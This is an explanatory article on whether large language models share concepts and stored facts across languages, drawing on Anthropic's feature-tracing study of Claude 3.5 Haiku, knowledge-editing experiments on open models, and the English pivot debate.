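# Do Behavioral Tests Support Claims That Language Models Share Concepts Across Languages?

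## What is claimed, what outsiders can test, and the rival explanations

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions in dozens of languages, although many of them learned mostly from English text. It is still unclear how much of what a model learns in one language it can use in another. Suppose a model correctly answers "Ottawa" when asked for the capital of Canada, first in French and then in Chinese. The same answers could come from one stored fact that the model can reach from either language, or from two unconnected ones, one learned from French text and the other from Chinese text.

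Anthropic, the developer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, has examined that model's internal workings. Its *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) considers whether a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" run side by side or all languages share a common core, and mostly favors the shared core. Nobody outside the company can repeat that inspection, but outsiders can question commercial models in many languages, and several groups have tried to infer from the answers alone whether the underlying knowledge is shared.

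### Models, features and APIs

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and writes an answer one token at a time. The English word "small" and the Chinese 小 are different tokens, and nothing in the tokens marks them as related. Any link between them has to come from training, in which developers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, to make the model better at predicting a huge body of text.

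A language model processes a question through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new set of numbers from the previous layer's. These numbers are the model's internal activity. Single units are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second tool to break the activity down into features. A feature is a pattern of activity that responds to a recognizable concept. It can be as narrow as one word or as broad as a mood, and it counts as language-independent if it responds to the same concept regardless of language. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) admit that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy" in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the technical paper behind Anthropic's claim.

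Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, meaning that its weights are not public and outsiders can use it only through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send text to the model and get text back. Researchers can ask it any question in any language, and can ask the same question a hundred times to see how the answers vary, since models usually choose their tokens partly at random. Some developers also sell fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the customer supplies. Researchers can use it to teach a model an invented fact in one language and then ask for that fact in another. They cannot use the API to read the model's internal activity, or to alter that activity in the middle of an answer and see what changes. They usually cannot see the training text either, so they have to guess which facts appeared in it in which languages.

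Outsiders are also losing some access. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organizations that had never used it, and active customers cannot start new jobs after January 6, 2027. OpenAI also scheduled the May 2024 version of GPT-4o for removal on October 23, 2026. Once a model is removed, ordinary customers can no longer repeat experiments on it.

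### Three claims that often run together

The claim that a language model shares concepts across languages can mean that the same features respond to "capital", *capitale* and 首都, which is roughly what Anthropic measured. It can also mean that the model stores a fact once, such as the link between Canada and Ottawa, and uses it to answer questions in every language. Or it can mean that the model goes through the same steps from question to answer whatever the language.

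Shared features do not guarantee shared facts. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLEKTIC*, give the example of Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. A model could have features for dubbing and for film actors that work in every language, yet connect Meister to Pitt only when prompted in German. Such gaps may be common. *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* (2024) reports that reasoning transfers between languages almost perfectly when it needs no stored facts, but that knowledge retrieval does not. It proposes that models reason with similar neurons in different languages but store knowledge separately. This is only a hypothesis, but it is coherent, so evidence of shared features is not enough to show that facts are shared.

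Even if a model stores a fact once for all languages, it may not produce the answer the same way in each. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 2, a model whose weights anyone can download, in Chinese for the capital of Canada. They found the right answer, Ottawa, in English in the middle layers, but the model's output was the Chinese for Toronto. They think the model retrieved the fact and then lost it in the last layers, where it switches to the language of the reply. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) places the split earlier. In its account, the representations of the subject and of the relation asked about are multilingual, but the extraction of the answer is already specific to a language. In both accounts the languages share part of the process before they diverge, so a wrong answer in Chinese is weak evidence that the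 model lacks the fact.

The literature does not always keep these claims apart. Anthropic says that shared features suggest Claude can learn something in one language and use it in another, which is a claim about facts rather than features. This is a reasonable guess that outsiders can test, but measuring features does not establish it. Terminology also varies between papers. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), which applies Anthropic's kind of method to open models, uses "pivot languages" for the shared representation itself, while other papers use "pivot" for English acting as a relay between languages.

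### The rival explanations

The most direct rival to shared storage is that the model stores a separate copy of a fact for each language. A model trained on thousands of French pages and thousands of Chinese pages that mention "Ottawa" next to "Canada" can learn the fact twice. In *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) describe a range from a distinct copy for each language to a single record that the model "decodes" into each language, and note that consistent answers can come from either. A single model may also do both. In *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) found that multilingual BERT, an older model trained on Wikipedia, represents some facts with different neurons in different languages and others with overlapping neurons.

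If a model stores a separate copy of each fact for each language, its success in a language should depend on how often text in that language states the fact. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, found that frequency explained most of what the open model OLMo recalled. If copies are separate, a model should also be unable to recall in French a fact that appears only in Korean text, and fine-tuning it on a fact in one language should not teach it that fact in others.

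The English pivot hypothesis is that models give matching answers by translating. The model turns the Chinese question into something close to English, retrieves Ottawa there, and converts the answer back. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) compares this hypothesis with two others, that models work in a language-neutral space and that they work in the language of the question. An English pivot conflicts with the claim that the common features are language-independent, but it is compatible with shared fact storage, since the model may well keep a single record of each fact in English-like form.

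If a model pivots through English, the English answer should appear in its middle layers before the answer in the target language does, as *Paths Not Taken* (2025) reasons. Researchers can check this directly in an open model. Tests from outside the model give less direct evidence. Facts that the model has in English should transfer best to other languages, and knowledge should transfer between French and Chinese no more easily than between either of them and English. Mistakes might also show the influence of English. Chinese has different names for Georgia the country and Georgia the American state, so a model that confused the two in Chinese would be making a mistake that is much easier to make in English.

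Shared spellings of names could explain transfer between languages more simply than shared concepts. "Tobias Meister" is spelled the same in German, Spanish and Indonesian, so a model that has linked that string to Brad Pitt can use the link wherever the string appears. In Korean or Hebrew, the name is written in different letters and therefore has different tokens. If shared spelling explains the transfer, answers should carry over well between languages with the same alphabet and poorly between languages with different alphabets, regardless of how closely the languages are related. Indonesian is a good test because it uses the Latin alphabet but is unrelated to German. However, a script effect would not refute shared storage, because a familiar spelling would also make a single shared record easier to find.

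A model may also answer a question correctly without having stored the fact. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) gives an example from BERT, an early language model. BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but it gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, which suggests it was relying on names. When Poerner and colleagues removed questions that contained their own answer (such as the maker of the Apple Watch) and questions about people with revealing names, the average score of BERT's smaller version fell from 29.2% to 20.2%.

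The same doubt applies to any question about a person. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, note that a model which completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may be recalling the author's birthplace or only guessing from a Swedish-sounding name. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, address this through their choice of wrong options. A Persian name suggests Iranian cities, so a model can often pick the right birthplace from a random list of cities without having learned it. When all the options are major Iranian cities, the name is of little help, so the score should drop if the model was guessing.

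Guessing from names complicates tests that look at mistakes. A name gives the same cue in each language, so a model that takes Ceccaldi for an Italian speaker in one language is likely to make the same mistake in another, even without a shared record of any fact about him. Such a guess may still draw on shared concept features, because connecting a type of name with a country in several languages could well require them. Guessing therefore weakens claims about stored facts more than claims about features.

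The last rival explanation matters most when researchers compare a large model with a small one, as Anthropic did, because the larger model may simply be better at everything. If a model answers half of all questions correctly in French and half in Chinese, with no connection between the two, it will get both versions right 25% of the time. If its accuracy rises to 90% in each language, that figure becomes 81%, still with no connection. If general accuracy is the explanation, agreement should rise as models improve, but the gap between their languages need not close. Consistent with this, *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) found that larger open models scored higher, but found no reliable evidence that they narrowed the gap between English and the original language of the questions.

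One partial remedy is the transfer score of Goldman and colleagues, which is the share of facts a model answers correctly in the source language that it also answers correctly in the target language. But a model that has only become better at Chinese will still score higher on transfer into Chinese. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, avoid this problem by dividing the accuracy a model gains from seeing a fact once in a foreign language by the accuracy it gains from seeing it once in the language of the test. General improvement raises both numbers but doesn't change the ratio. The method requires control over the training text, which outsiders don't have for a closed model.

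### How much a result counts for

Most of the results that outsiders can obtain fit more than one of these accounts, so it means little that a result fits shared storage. A result supports an account only as far as it is likelier under that account than under its rivals. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

likelihood ratio = P(result if the account is true) ÷ P(result if the rival is true)

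Multiplying the odds one gave the account before the test by this ratio yields the odds one should give it afterwards.

The probabilities that follow are invented. Under shared storage, the probability of the correct answers about Ottawa in French and Chinese might be 0.90, a little below certainty because the model can make mistakes when it switches languages. Under separate copies, it might be 0.85, since text in both languages mentions Canada's capital often enough for a model to learn the fact separately in each. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.06, so someone who began with even odds between the two accounts would move from 50% to 51% in favor of shared storage.

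If only German sources cover a question, the probability of a correct answer in Korean might be 0.60 under shared storage and 0.10 under separate copies. The 0.10 allows for a stray Korean page or a lucky guess. The ratio is 6, so a correct answer would move the same person from 50% to about 86%. A failure would have a ratio of 0.40 to 0.90, or about 0.44, and would move the person from 50% down to about 31%.

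Each ratio compares two particular explanations. If the German fact can be guessed from a name, cue guessing might produce the right Korean answer with a probability of 0.50, and the ratio for shared storage over cue guessing is only 1.2. Asking more easy questions does not solve the problem either, because the ratio of 1.06 depends on a guess that separate copies would produce the right answer with a probability of 0.85. If the true probability were 0.92, the ratio would fall below 1, and each further correct answer about a famous capital would count slightly against shared storage.

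## Anthropic's measurement of shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's researchers could record the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they did not have to infer its workings from its answers. They noted which features were active when the model processed the same text in English, French and Chinese, and altered some of them to see whether the output changed. Lindsey and colleagues report the results, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method.

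### How Anthropic finds features and traces an answer

In each layer of a model like Haiku, attention moves information between tokens, and a block of artificial neurons called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes the information at each token. To find features, Anthropic trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the MLPs using different units, only a few of which are active at once. These units are the features, and researchers often call the full set a dictionary.

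A feature reads the model's activity at one layer. If what it reads passes a threshold, the feature becomes active and contributes to the transcoder's prediction of the MLP output at that layer and every later one. Training adjusts the features to make the following total as small as possible:

loss = prediction error + λ × penalty for feature activity

The penalty keeps the number of active features low, and λ sets its weight relative to accuracy. The training doesn't specify which concepts to find or which words in different languages mean the same thing. Researchers label each feature afterwards by reading passages that activate it. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its predictions have an error of 21.7%, so it doesn't capture a good part of the model's activity.

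To trace one answer, the researchers put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. They add back its errors on that prompt as fixed corrections, so that the output matches Haiku's exactly, and they also hold the attention patterns fixed. The direct effect of one feature on another is then a simple product:

effect of A on B = activity of A × weight of the connection from A to B

The result is an attribution graph, a map of the paths that lead from the words of the prompt through the features to the answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph to the features responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of features about tenfold. They then group features with similar roles by hand, for example several that respond to smallness.

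An attribution graph describes the substitute, and Haiku itself may work differently. The LessWrong post *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* gives a toy example in which a transcoder of this type replaces a chain of several steps with direct links, so it produces the right outputs through steps the original model does not use. Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs on 20 prompts by switching features off one at a time. The influence that a graph assigned to a feature correlated at 0.72 with the change in the features downstream of it. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes. They treat the graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features in Haiku itself.

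### The opposite of "small" in three languages

In the main multilingual example, Haiku completed the sentence *The opposite of "small" is* in English, French and Chinese, each time with a word for "large" in that language.

The three graphs have much the same structure. Features for smallness and for antonyms activate features for largeness, and all of these respond to text in many languages. At the same time, other features track the language of the prompt, partly from the opening quotation mark, and make the model more likely to output "large", *grand* or 大 accordingly. The French word *contraire* is split into two tokens, which the model has to combine before the language-independent features respond.

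The antonym features seem to act by changing where the model directs its attention, but the graphs cannot show how this important step works because the method holds attention fixed. Four months later, Anthropic published *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a way to add attention to the graphs.

The groups that the researchers labeled multilingual contain 27 features. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 (37%) appeared in all three pruned graphs, because pruning removes features that are active but do little to produce the answer. The 37% figure is therefore the better guide to whether Haiku goes through the same steps in each language. It may be somewhat too low, since a feature just below the pruning threshold in one language counts as absent there. Neither count can be used to estimate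 how much of Haiku's activity is shared, because the researchers counted only features in groups they had already judged multilingual.

### Changing the answer from inside

A feature could be active in three languages and still have no effect on the answer. To rule this out, Lindsey and colleagues divided the task into an operation (finding an antonym), a word to apply it to ("small") and an output language, and tried to change each one separately.

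The researchers first changed the operation from antonym to synonym. They collected a group of synonym features in the middle layers from the English prompt *A synonym of "small" is*. In each of the three original prompts, they then suppressed the antonym features and activated these synonym features instead. Haiku answered "little" in English and gave words for "tiny" in French and Chinese, even though the synonym features came from an English prompt.

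To change the answer, the researchers set the antonym features to minus five times their normal activity and the synonym features to six times their activity in the synonym prompt. They call this strength unnatural. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that such large changes are necessary because the chosen features carry only part of the mechanism, and the rest of the model still promotes the original answer. Changes this large also move the model outside its usual range of activity, so the experiment is better evidence that these features can control the operation than that Haiku normally relies on them alone. The answer flipped at about the same strength, roughly fourfold, in all three languages, which is reassuring because French and Chinese would probably need a stronger intervention if the features mainly served English.

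Changing the word was easier. Lindsey and colleagues replaced early-layer features for small size with features for heat, taken from an English prompt about "hot". They only had to set the heat features to 1.5 times their normal activity and the size features to minus 0.5 times theirs for Haiku to answer with the word for "cold" in each language. This is the most convincing of the three experiments because the strengths were close to what the model produces by itself.

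To change the output language, the researchers swapped the early features that detect the text's language, again using strengths of minus five and plus six. The English prompt then produced the Chinese word for "big", the Chinese prompt produced *grand*, and the French prompt produced "big". Haiku still solved the same problem, which suggests that it keeps the choice of language at least partly separate from the meaning.

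The experiments are strong evidence that Haiku does not handle this task with three unconnected mechanisms. They are much weaker evidence against an English pivot. If the model converted the Chinese prompt into something English-like, features from an English prompt would also work in the Chinese one. Inserting features from a Chinese prompt into the English one would be a useful additional test, though a model with a strong pivot might pass it too.

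The graphs do contain signs that English has a special role in the model. Lindsey and colleagues found that the language-independent features for largeness often connect more strongly to "large" and "big" than to the equivalents in other languages. French and Chinese answers depend more on additional features that promote a particular word in a particular language. The English quotation-mark features work indirectly, by suppressing features that would otherwise suppress "large" and promote its foreign equivalents. The researchers conclude that the middle of the model is genuinely multilingual and that English is its default output. This seems a fair reading, but it partly supports the pivot account, and there is no sharp distinction between a neutral representation that leans towards English and an English-like representation that serves every language.

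### Overlap between translated paragraphs

To find out whether sharing extends beyond a few short prompts, the researchers took paragraphs on a wide range of topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each paragraph, pair of languages and layer, they listed every feature that became active anywhere in the text and calculated:

overlap = features active in both versions ÷ features active in either version

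An overlap of 0 means the two versions share no active features, and 1 means they activate exactly the same ones. Some features will be active in almost any text, so the researchers also calculated the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an English paragraph activates 500 features in some layer and its French translation activates 400, of which 150 are the same. Then 500 + 400 − 150 = 750 features are active in at least one version, so the overlap is 150 ÷ 750 = 0.20. If an unrelated French paragraph also activates 400 features but shares only 60 with the English one, the overlap is 60 ÷ 840, or about 0.07. Only the difference between 0.20 and 0.07 can be attributed to the common meaning. The overlap of 0.20 is also smaller than the share of each version's features that are common to both, which is 30% for the English and 37.5%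 for the French translation.

Overlap was low in the first and last layers of Haiku and higher in the middle. This fits the idea that a model turns words into more abstract representations and later turns those back into words. The scale on the published plot is marked only up to 0.3, so even in the middle layers, most features active in at least one version were active in just one.

The measure can understate or overstate how much languages share. Transcoders tend to split a general concept into several narrow features, and if the splits follow language, two features can have the same function and still count as different. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that makes Haiku write "during". They tried twelve English prompts that Haiku completes with that word, and no feature was active on all of them. Because of such splitting, Lindsey and colleagues call the generalization they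 detect a lower bound. The score could also be too high, because the formula gives a faint, accidental activation as much weight as a strong one.

Anthropic later looked into this second problem in *Circuits Updates*, where Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) noticed that overlap rises with the length of the text. Longer passages might collect more accidental activations, or the model might build up a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes the text. To test this, they compared the first sentences of English and French paragraphs with the last sentences, which are not longer on average. The last sentences overlapped more than the first in matching paragraphs but less in unrelated ones. Neither accidental activations nor features that only track position in the text should produce that pattern. Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates like preliminary results at a lab meeting, but the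 test is sensible and supports the view that overlap reflects meaning. The effect of length also means that an overlap score is not a fixed property of a model.

### Does sharing grow with scale?

Anthropic says in its post for general readers that shared circuitry increases with model scale, and that Haiku shares "more than twice the proportion" of its features between languages as a smaller model does. The technical paper makes a similar claim about scale, but its section on languages shows only the two models' overlap curves and does not give the ratio.

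The smaller model is an 18-layer research model that Anthropic also used to develop the tracing method. Lindsey and colleagues describe the plots as showing higher overlap in Haiku, with the largest advantage for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, pairs that do not share an alphabet. English and French share more features in both models, and the gap between the models is smaller. "More than twice" therefore probably refers to a pair that includes Chinese, perhaps in the middle layers. Anthropic does not say which pair or layers it used, or whether it first subtracted the overlap of unrelated paragraphs.

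Subtracting the baseline, which is the overlap between unrelated paragraphs, could change the ratio a lot. As an invented example, suppose translated paragraphs have an overlap of 0.20 in the large model and 0.12 in the small one, while unrelated paragraphs have 0.05 and 0.06. The large model's overlap is about 1.7 times the small model's before subtracting the baseline and 2.5 times after, so the same curves could support "less than twice" or "more than twice".

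The dictionaries also differ. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for the largest one they trained on each model:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active features per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Prediction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Tokens used to train the dictionary | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Type of training text | pretraining only | pretraining and fine-tuning |

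These differences do not clearly favor either model. Haiku has more active features per token, but they make up a slightly smaller share of its dictionary (about 8 per million, against 9), so coincidence alone would not give it more overlap. Features also become less general as a dictionary grows, which should lower Haiku's score and make its lead more impressive. But Haiku's dictionary misses almost twice as much of the model's activity. If the missing part is mostly language-specific, the overlap score overstates how multilingual Haiku is.

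Anthropic could settle part of this by comparing the two models at equal dictionary size, since Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on both, starting at 300,000 features. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for Haiku. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) offers the method for models with public weights, and Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have built their own versions.

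Even a perfect comparison of these two models would be weak evidence about the effect of scale, because they differ in more than size. The smaller model had only the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, while Haiku was trained further. The two may also have been trained on different amounts of Chinese. A model that is poor at Chinese will represent Chinese paragraphs badly, so those representations will have little in common with those of the English translations. This could explain why the gap is widest for pairs with Chinese, even if larger models have no special tendency to merge languages. Haiku probably does share more features across languages than the research model, but the ratio is too poorly specified to use as a measurement, and establishing a trend with scale would require a series of models that differ in size and little else.

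### From shared features to learning across languages

There is a good argument for Anthropic's suggestion that Claude can use in one language what it learned in another. Training changes the connections between parts of the model that are active together. If a French article mostly activates language-independent features, training on it will strengthen connections that the model also uses in Chinese. But the article also activates French-specific features, and training could attach the new fact to those. The overlap scores show that both kinds of feature are common, but they don't measure which kind a new fact becomes attached to.

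The overlap experiment also could not detect whether a model shares stored facts across languages. Two models could have the same features for Brad Pitt, dubbing and Tobias Meister, while only the first connects Pitt to Meister outside German. If both read a German paragraph about Meister's work for Pitt and then its Korean translation, the same features would become active in both models, because the text itself mentions Pitt, Meister and dubbing. Their overlap scores would be about equal, even though only the first model could answer a Korean question about who dubs Pitt.

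The experiment records which features are active but not how they are connected, and the connections would hold the fact. The model also does not have to recall anything, because the paragraph supplies the information. If the model has shared concepts in both cases, a high overlap is about as probable under separate copies of facts as under shared storage, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Lindsey and colleagues also used three prompts that come closer to a test of facts, asking Haiku in all three languages for the color of eggplants, the capital of Peru and the chemical symbol for gold. In the Peru example, language-independent features for Peru and for capitals led to a feature for saying "Lima" in each language. A model that stored facts in a form shared across languages would have internal connections like this one. Depending on the prompt and the language, the shared features carried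 between 10% and 58% of the paths to the answer, although they made up at most 2.6% of the graph.

This is evidence that Haiku uses some of the same connections to recall a well-known fact in different languages. At the lower end of the range, however, most of the influence took other paths, which may or may not be shared by the three languages. The facts are also as familiar as Canada's capital, and a shared connection formed with help from text in all three languages does not show that Haiku could recall in Chinese a fact it had seen only in French.

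### Later claims from Anthropic

In October 2025 Anthropic extended the idea of shared features from languages to pictures made of text. Willison (2025), in *Visual Features Across Modalities*, quotes its finding that one feature responds to the eyes in a face drawn with keyboard characters, to eyes in the code for a vector image, and to eyes in prose in various languages. This makes it more plausible that Claude's features respond to meaning, since a row of punctuation marks has even less in common with the English word "eyes" than a Chinese word does. The finding is again about concepts, so it does not show whether facts learned in one language are available in another.

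*One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026) reports that Anthropic research published in July 2026 found that Claude expresses different values depending on the language of the conversation. For example, it tends to be warm and reassuring in Hindi, more rigorous and challenging in Russian and English, and brief and deferential in Arabic. These findings do not contradict the Haiku study, which found language-specific features alongside the shared ones. But they make it harder to infer a model's internal representations from its answers, because a model can use the same concepts in two languages and still respond differently.

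## Open models, where answers and internal representations can be compared

An open model's weights are public, so outsiders can ask it the same questions they would ask Claude and then examine its internal representations, or change its weights and see which answers change. Ifergan and colleagues used this access to study how much can be inferred from matching answers. They overwrote a fact in one language and asked about it in others.

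Suppose a model answers "Leipzig" when asked in English or French where Bach was born, and researchers alter its weights until its English answer is "Berlin." If the French answer also changes to "Berlin," the two languages probably use the same stored fact. If it stays "Leipzig," the model may store a separate copy for French.

### Overwriting a fact in one language

For each fact, Ifergan and colleagues counted the languages in which a model knows it, meaning that it answers correctly in that language. They also counted the languages that an edit reaches, meaning that the model gives the new, false answer there after an edit in one language. For a pair of languages, their measure of consistency counts only correct answers and is the same as the transfer score. The measure for edits is:

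spread from A to B = edits that also change the answer in B ÷ edits that work in A

The facts came from CLIKE, a dataset the researchers built with about 35,000 facts from Wikidata in 13 languages and seven scripts. It covers 14 relations, such as a person's birth city, and phrases each relation in three ways per language. Professional translators or native speakers corrected the wording. For the edits, the researchers picked 500 facts that a model knew in each language and took the false answers from other facts of the same kind, so that a city replaced a city.

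They tested models with about 7 billion weights: the multilingual BLOOM, the Chinese-English Qwen, and Llama 2 and Mistral, which they class as English models. They also tested a version of Llama 2 with extra training in Chinese and a version of Mistral with extra training in Hebrew.

The main editing method, MEMIT, treats several middle layers like a lookup table and calculates small changes to the weights that should replace one entry. A related method, ROME, changes a single layer. The third method fine-tunes the middle layers on one sentence that contains the false answer.

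On average, the models recalled 42.5% of the facts in at least one language, but only 27.6% in their best single language and 11.8% across all 13. If the models stored each fact once and could use it equally well in every language, these figures would be much closer together.

In every model, the average fact was known in more languages than the average edit spread to. BLOOM had the highest figures for pairs of languages with different scripts, but even there consistency averaged 36% and the spread of edits only 8.4%. In most of the models, answers in Chinese, Japanese, Hebrew and Arabic agreed with one another fairly often, but edits rarely spread between these languages.

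Answers in Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian agreed less with one another than with answers in Latin-alphabet languages, but edits spread more easily among the three. Anyone who ranked pairs of languages by their matching answers would therefore have misjudged which pairs share more. This is a more serious problem for outside tests than a general overestimate, which a researcher could at least try to correct.

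Part of the mismatch may arise because some facts are more famous than others. If a model knows few facts in Bulgarian, they are probably famous ones that it also learned from English text. When models knew a fact in a Cyrillic-script language, they also knew it in a Latin-script one about 40–60% of the time, compared with 10–20% in the other direction. Ifergan and colleagues suggest that knowledge passes more easily from Cyrillic to Latin because the models represent facts more robustly in Latin scripts. But models that store facts separately for each language would show the same asymmetry if they stored more facts in English, French and Spanish.

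Script was the best predictor of whether edits made in one language reached another. In Mistral, an average of 37.6% of edits spread between languages with the same script. There were exceptions, such as the 28% of Italian edits in BLOOM that reached Hindi, which uses a different script. Extra training helped only a little. In the Hebrew version of Mistral, 10% of edits made in Hebrew reached English, and 6% of edits made in English reached Hebrew.

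### Whether the editing is at fault

An edit's failure to spread to other languages is evidence that the model stores separate copies of a fact only if the edit would have spread from a shared copy. Editing methods are imperfect, and an edit might change the model's answer to one question without changing the stored fact. Ifergan and colleagues reply that their three editing methods gave similar results, with a correlation of 0.87. The edited models also still answered unrelated questions correctly more than 70% of the time on average.

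The correlation shows that the methods agree on which pairs of languages share more. It does not show that any of them measures how much they share. The results for English edits in Mistral illustrate the difference:

| Where the false answer appeared | ROME | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged over English wordings | 66% | 30% |
| French | 42% | 15% |
| Chinese | 1% | 1% |

Fine-tuning produced the false answer 98% of the time for the exact English prompt, but for only 30% of the English wordings. The English row is therefore a rough upper limit on what each method can detect. The false answer spread to French at about half to two-thirds of the English rate, and to Chinese at about 2–3% of it. Weak editing could explain why the columns differ, but not why French and Chinese differ so much within each column.

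Shared spelling might explain the gap between French and Chinese, since an edit that only makes the letters of "Berlin" more likely would count as having spread to French. Edits involving birth and death years, which many languages write with the same digits, did spread well. But edits involving the names of authors and film directors spread poorly, even though languages with the same alphabet usually spell those names alike, so spelling is probably not the whole explanation.

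An edit might also change only a final, English-specific step without changing a record shared across languages. Ifergan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods mostly target the middle layers and that a model may reach an answer through several pathways.

Later studies differ on whether an edit made in one language carries over to others. *CLM-Bench* (2026) found that the weight changes for an edit in one language are nearly orthogonal to those for another, and offers this as the reason edits fail to transfer. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) reports that edits made with its own method can spread to languages in which they were never made. Low transfer therefore depends partly on the editing method. The experiments are good evidence that matching answers do not establish shared storage, but they cannot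 show what fraction of facts a model stores only once.

### Shared features in open models

Editing tests whether languages share facts. Several groups have tested the weaker claim that languages share concepts by looking for language-independent features in open models, much as Anthropic did in Haiku.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* examines how much the mixture of training languages matters, a question that Anthropic's comparison left open. Its researchers trained small models from scratch on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English's share of the text ranged from 90% to 20% across the mixtures, and the other four languages shared the rest equally. The main models had 12 layers and about 178 million weights. All of them used a tokenizer built from equal amounts of each language, so the tokenizer could not explain differences between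 the mixtures.

The researchers then scored each feature by how evenly it responded to the five languages:

score = −Σ p log p ÷ log 5

Here p is the share of the feature's active passages in a given language, and the sum runs over all five languages. A feature that responds only to Arabic scores 0, one that responds equally to two languages scores 0.43, and one that responds equally to all five scores 1.

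In every mixture, the average score was low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the end. The same pattern appeared in a model trained on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, and in Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model with about a billion weights. It did not appear in a set of four-layer models. These results are good evidence that features can become multilingual without a dominant language, at least in models with enough layers.

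Although the models shared features across languages, they still did worse in Arabic, partly because the tokenizer often broke Arabic words into small fragments that the first layers had to reassemble. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on one of its weaker languages, the late layers, where features tend to be language-specific, changed most. A poor answer in Arabic may therefore come from trouble with reading or writing Arabic, even if the features in the middle layers are largely shared across languages.

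Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, studied larger models and more languages, but looked at grammar rather than facts. They compared Llama 3 8B, whose training text was over 90% English, with Aya 23 8B, which its developers built for 23 languages. To find features, they used a sparse autoencoder, which is similar to a transcoder but reconstructs the activity at one point in the model. They also trained simple classifiers to recognize grammatical concepts, such as plural or past tense, in each language from the activity in the middle layer.

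For each concept, the 32 features that most influenced the classifier in one language overlapped with those in another by up to 50%. Under the overlap formula, which Anthropic also used, 50% means that two languages share about 21 of their 32 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The overlap was about as large in Llama as in Aya, so sharing does not seem to require a balanced mix of languages in training.

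Brinkmann and colleagues also removed the features shared by at least two languages, and the accuracy of the classifiers for Llama fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced accuracy to 64%. They could often change the tense, number or gender of a translation by altering a single feature, although they had to push some features well beyond their normal range. These results are strong evidence for shared grammatical concepts, though not for shared facts.

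Ifergan and colleagues found that script strongly affects the spread of facts, which raises the question of whether script also separates concepts. Serbian is a good test because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and converting between them does not change the meaning. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, used Google's Gemma 3 models to compare 30 Serbian sentences in both alphabets. The two versions share no tokens.

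Karne used the same overlap formula as Anthropic, but counted only the features active at the last token of each sentence. Averaged over five model sizes and several layers, the results were:

| Sentences compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence in two scripts | 0.58 |
| Serbian sentence and a paraphrase in the other script | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences in two scripts | 0.28 |
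| Unrelated Serbian and English sentences | 0.19 |

Paraphrases within one script or language averaged about 0.54, so changing the alphabet altered the features slightly less than changing the wording. A model can evidently use the same features even when the tokens differ. However, the sample is small, and Karne did not alter any features to see whether they affect the output. Serbian in two alphabets is also an easier case than Serbian and Chinese, because the grammar and vocabulary are the same in both alphabets.

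Script may therefore hinder the sharing of facts much more than the sharing of concepts, but the experiments differ in too many ways to prove this.

### The dispute over an English pivot

Shared features could still be English in disguise. Much of the evidence on this comes from a technique called the logit lens. A model normally converts its internal activity into words only after the last layer, using a matrix U that gives every token a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix earlier:

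token probabilities at layer j = softmax(U × activity at layer j)

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The result shows which word the model would produce if it stopped at layer j.

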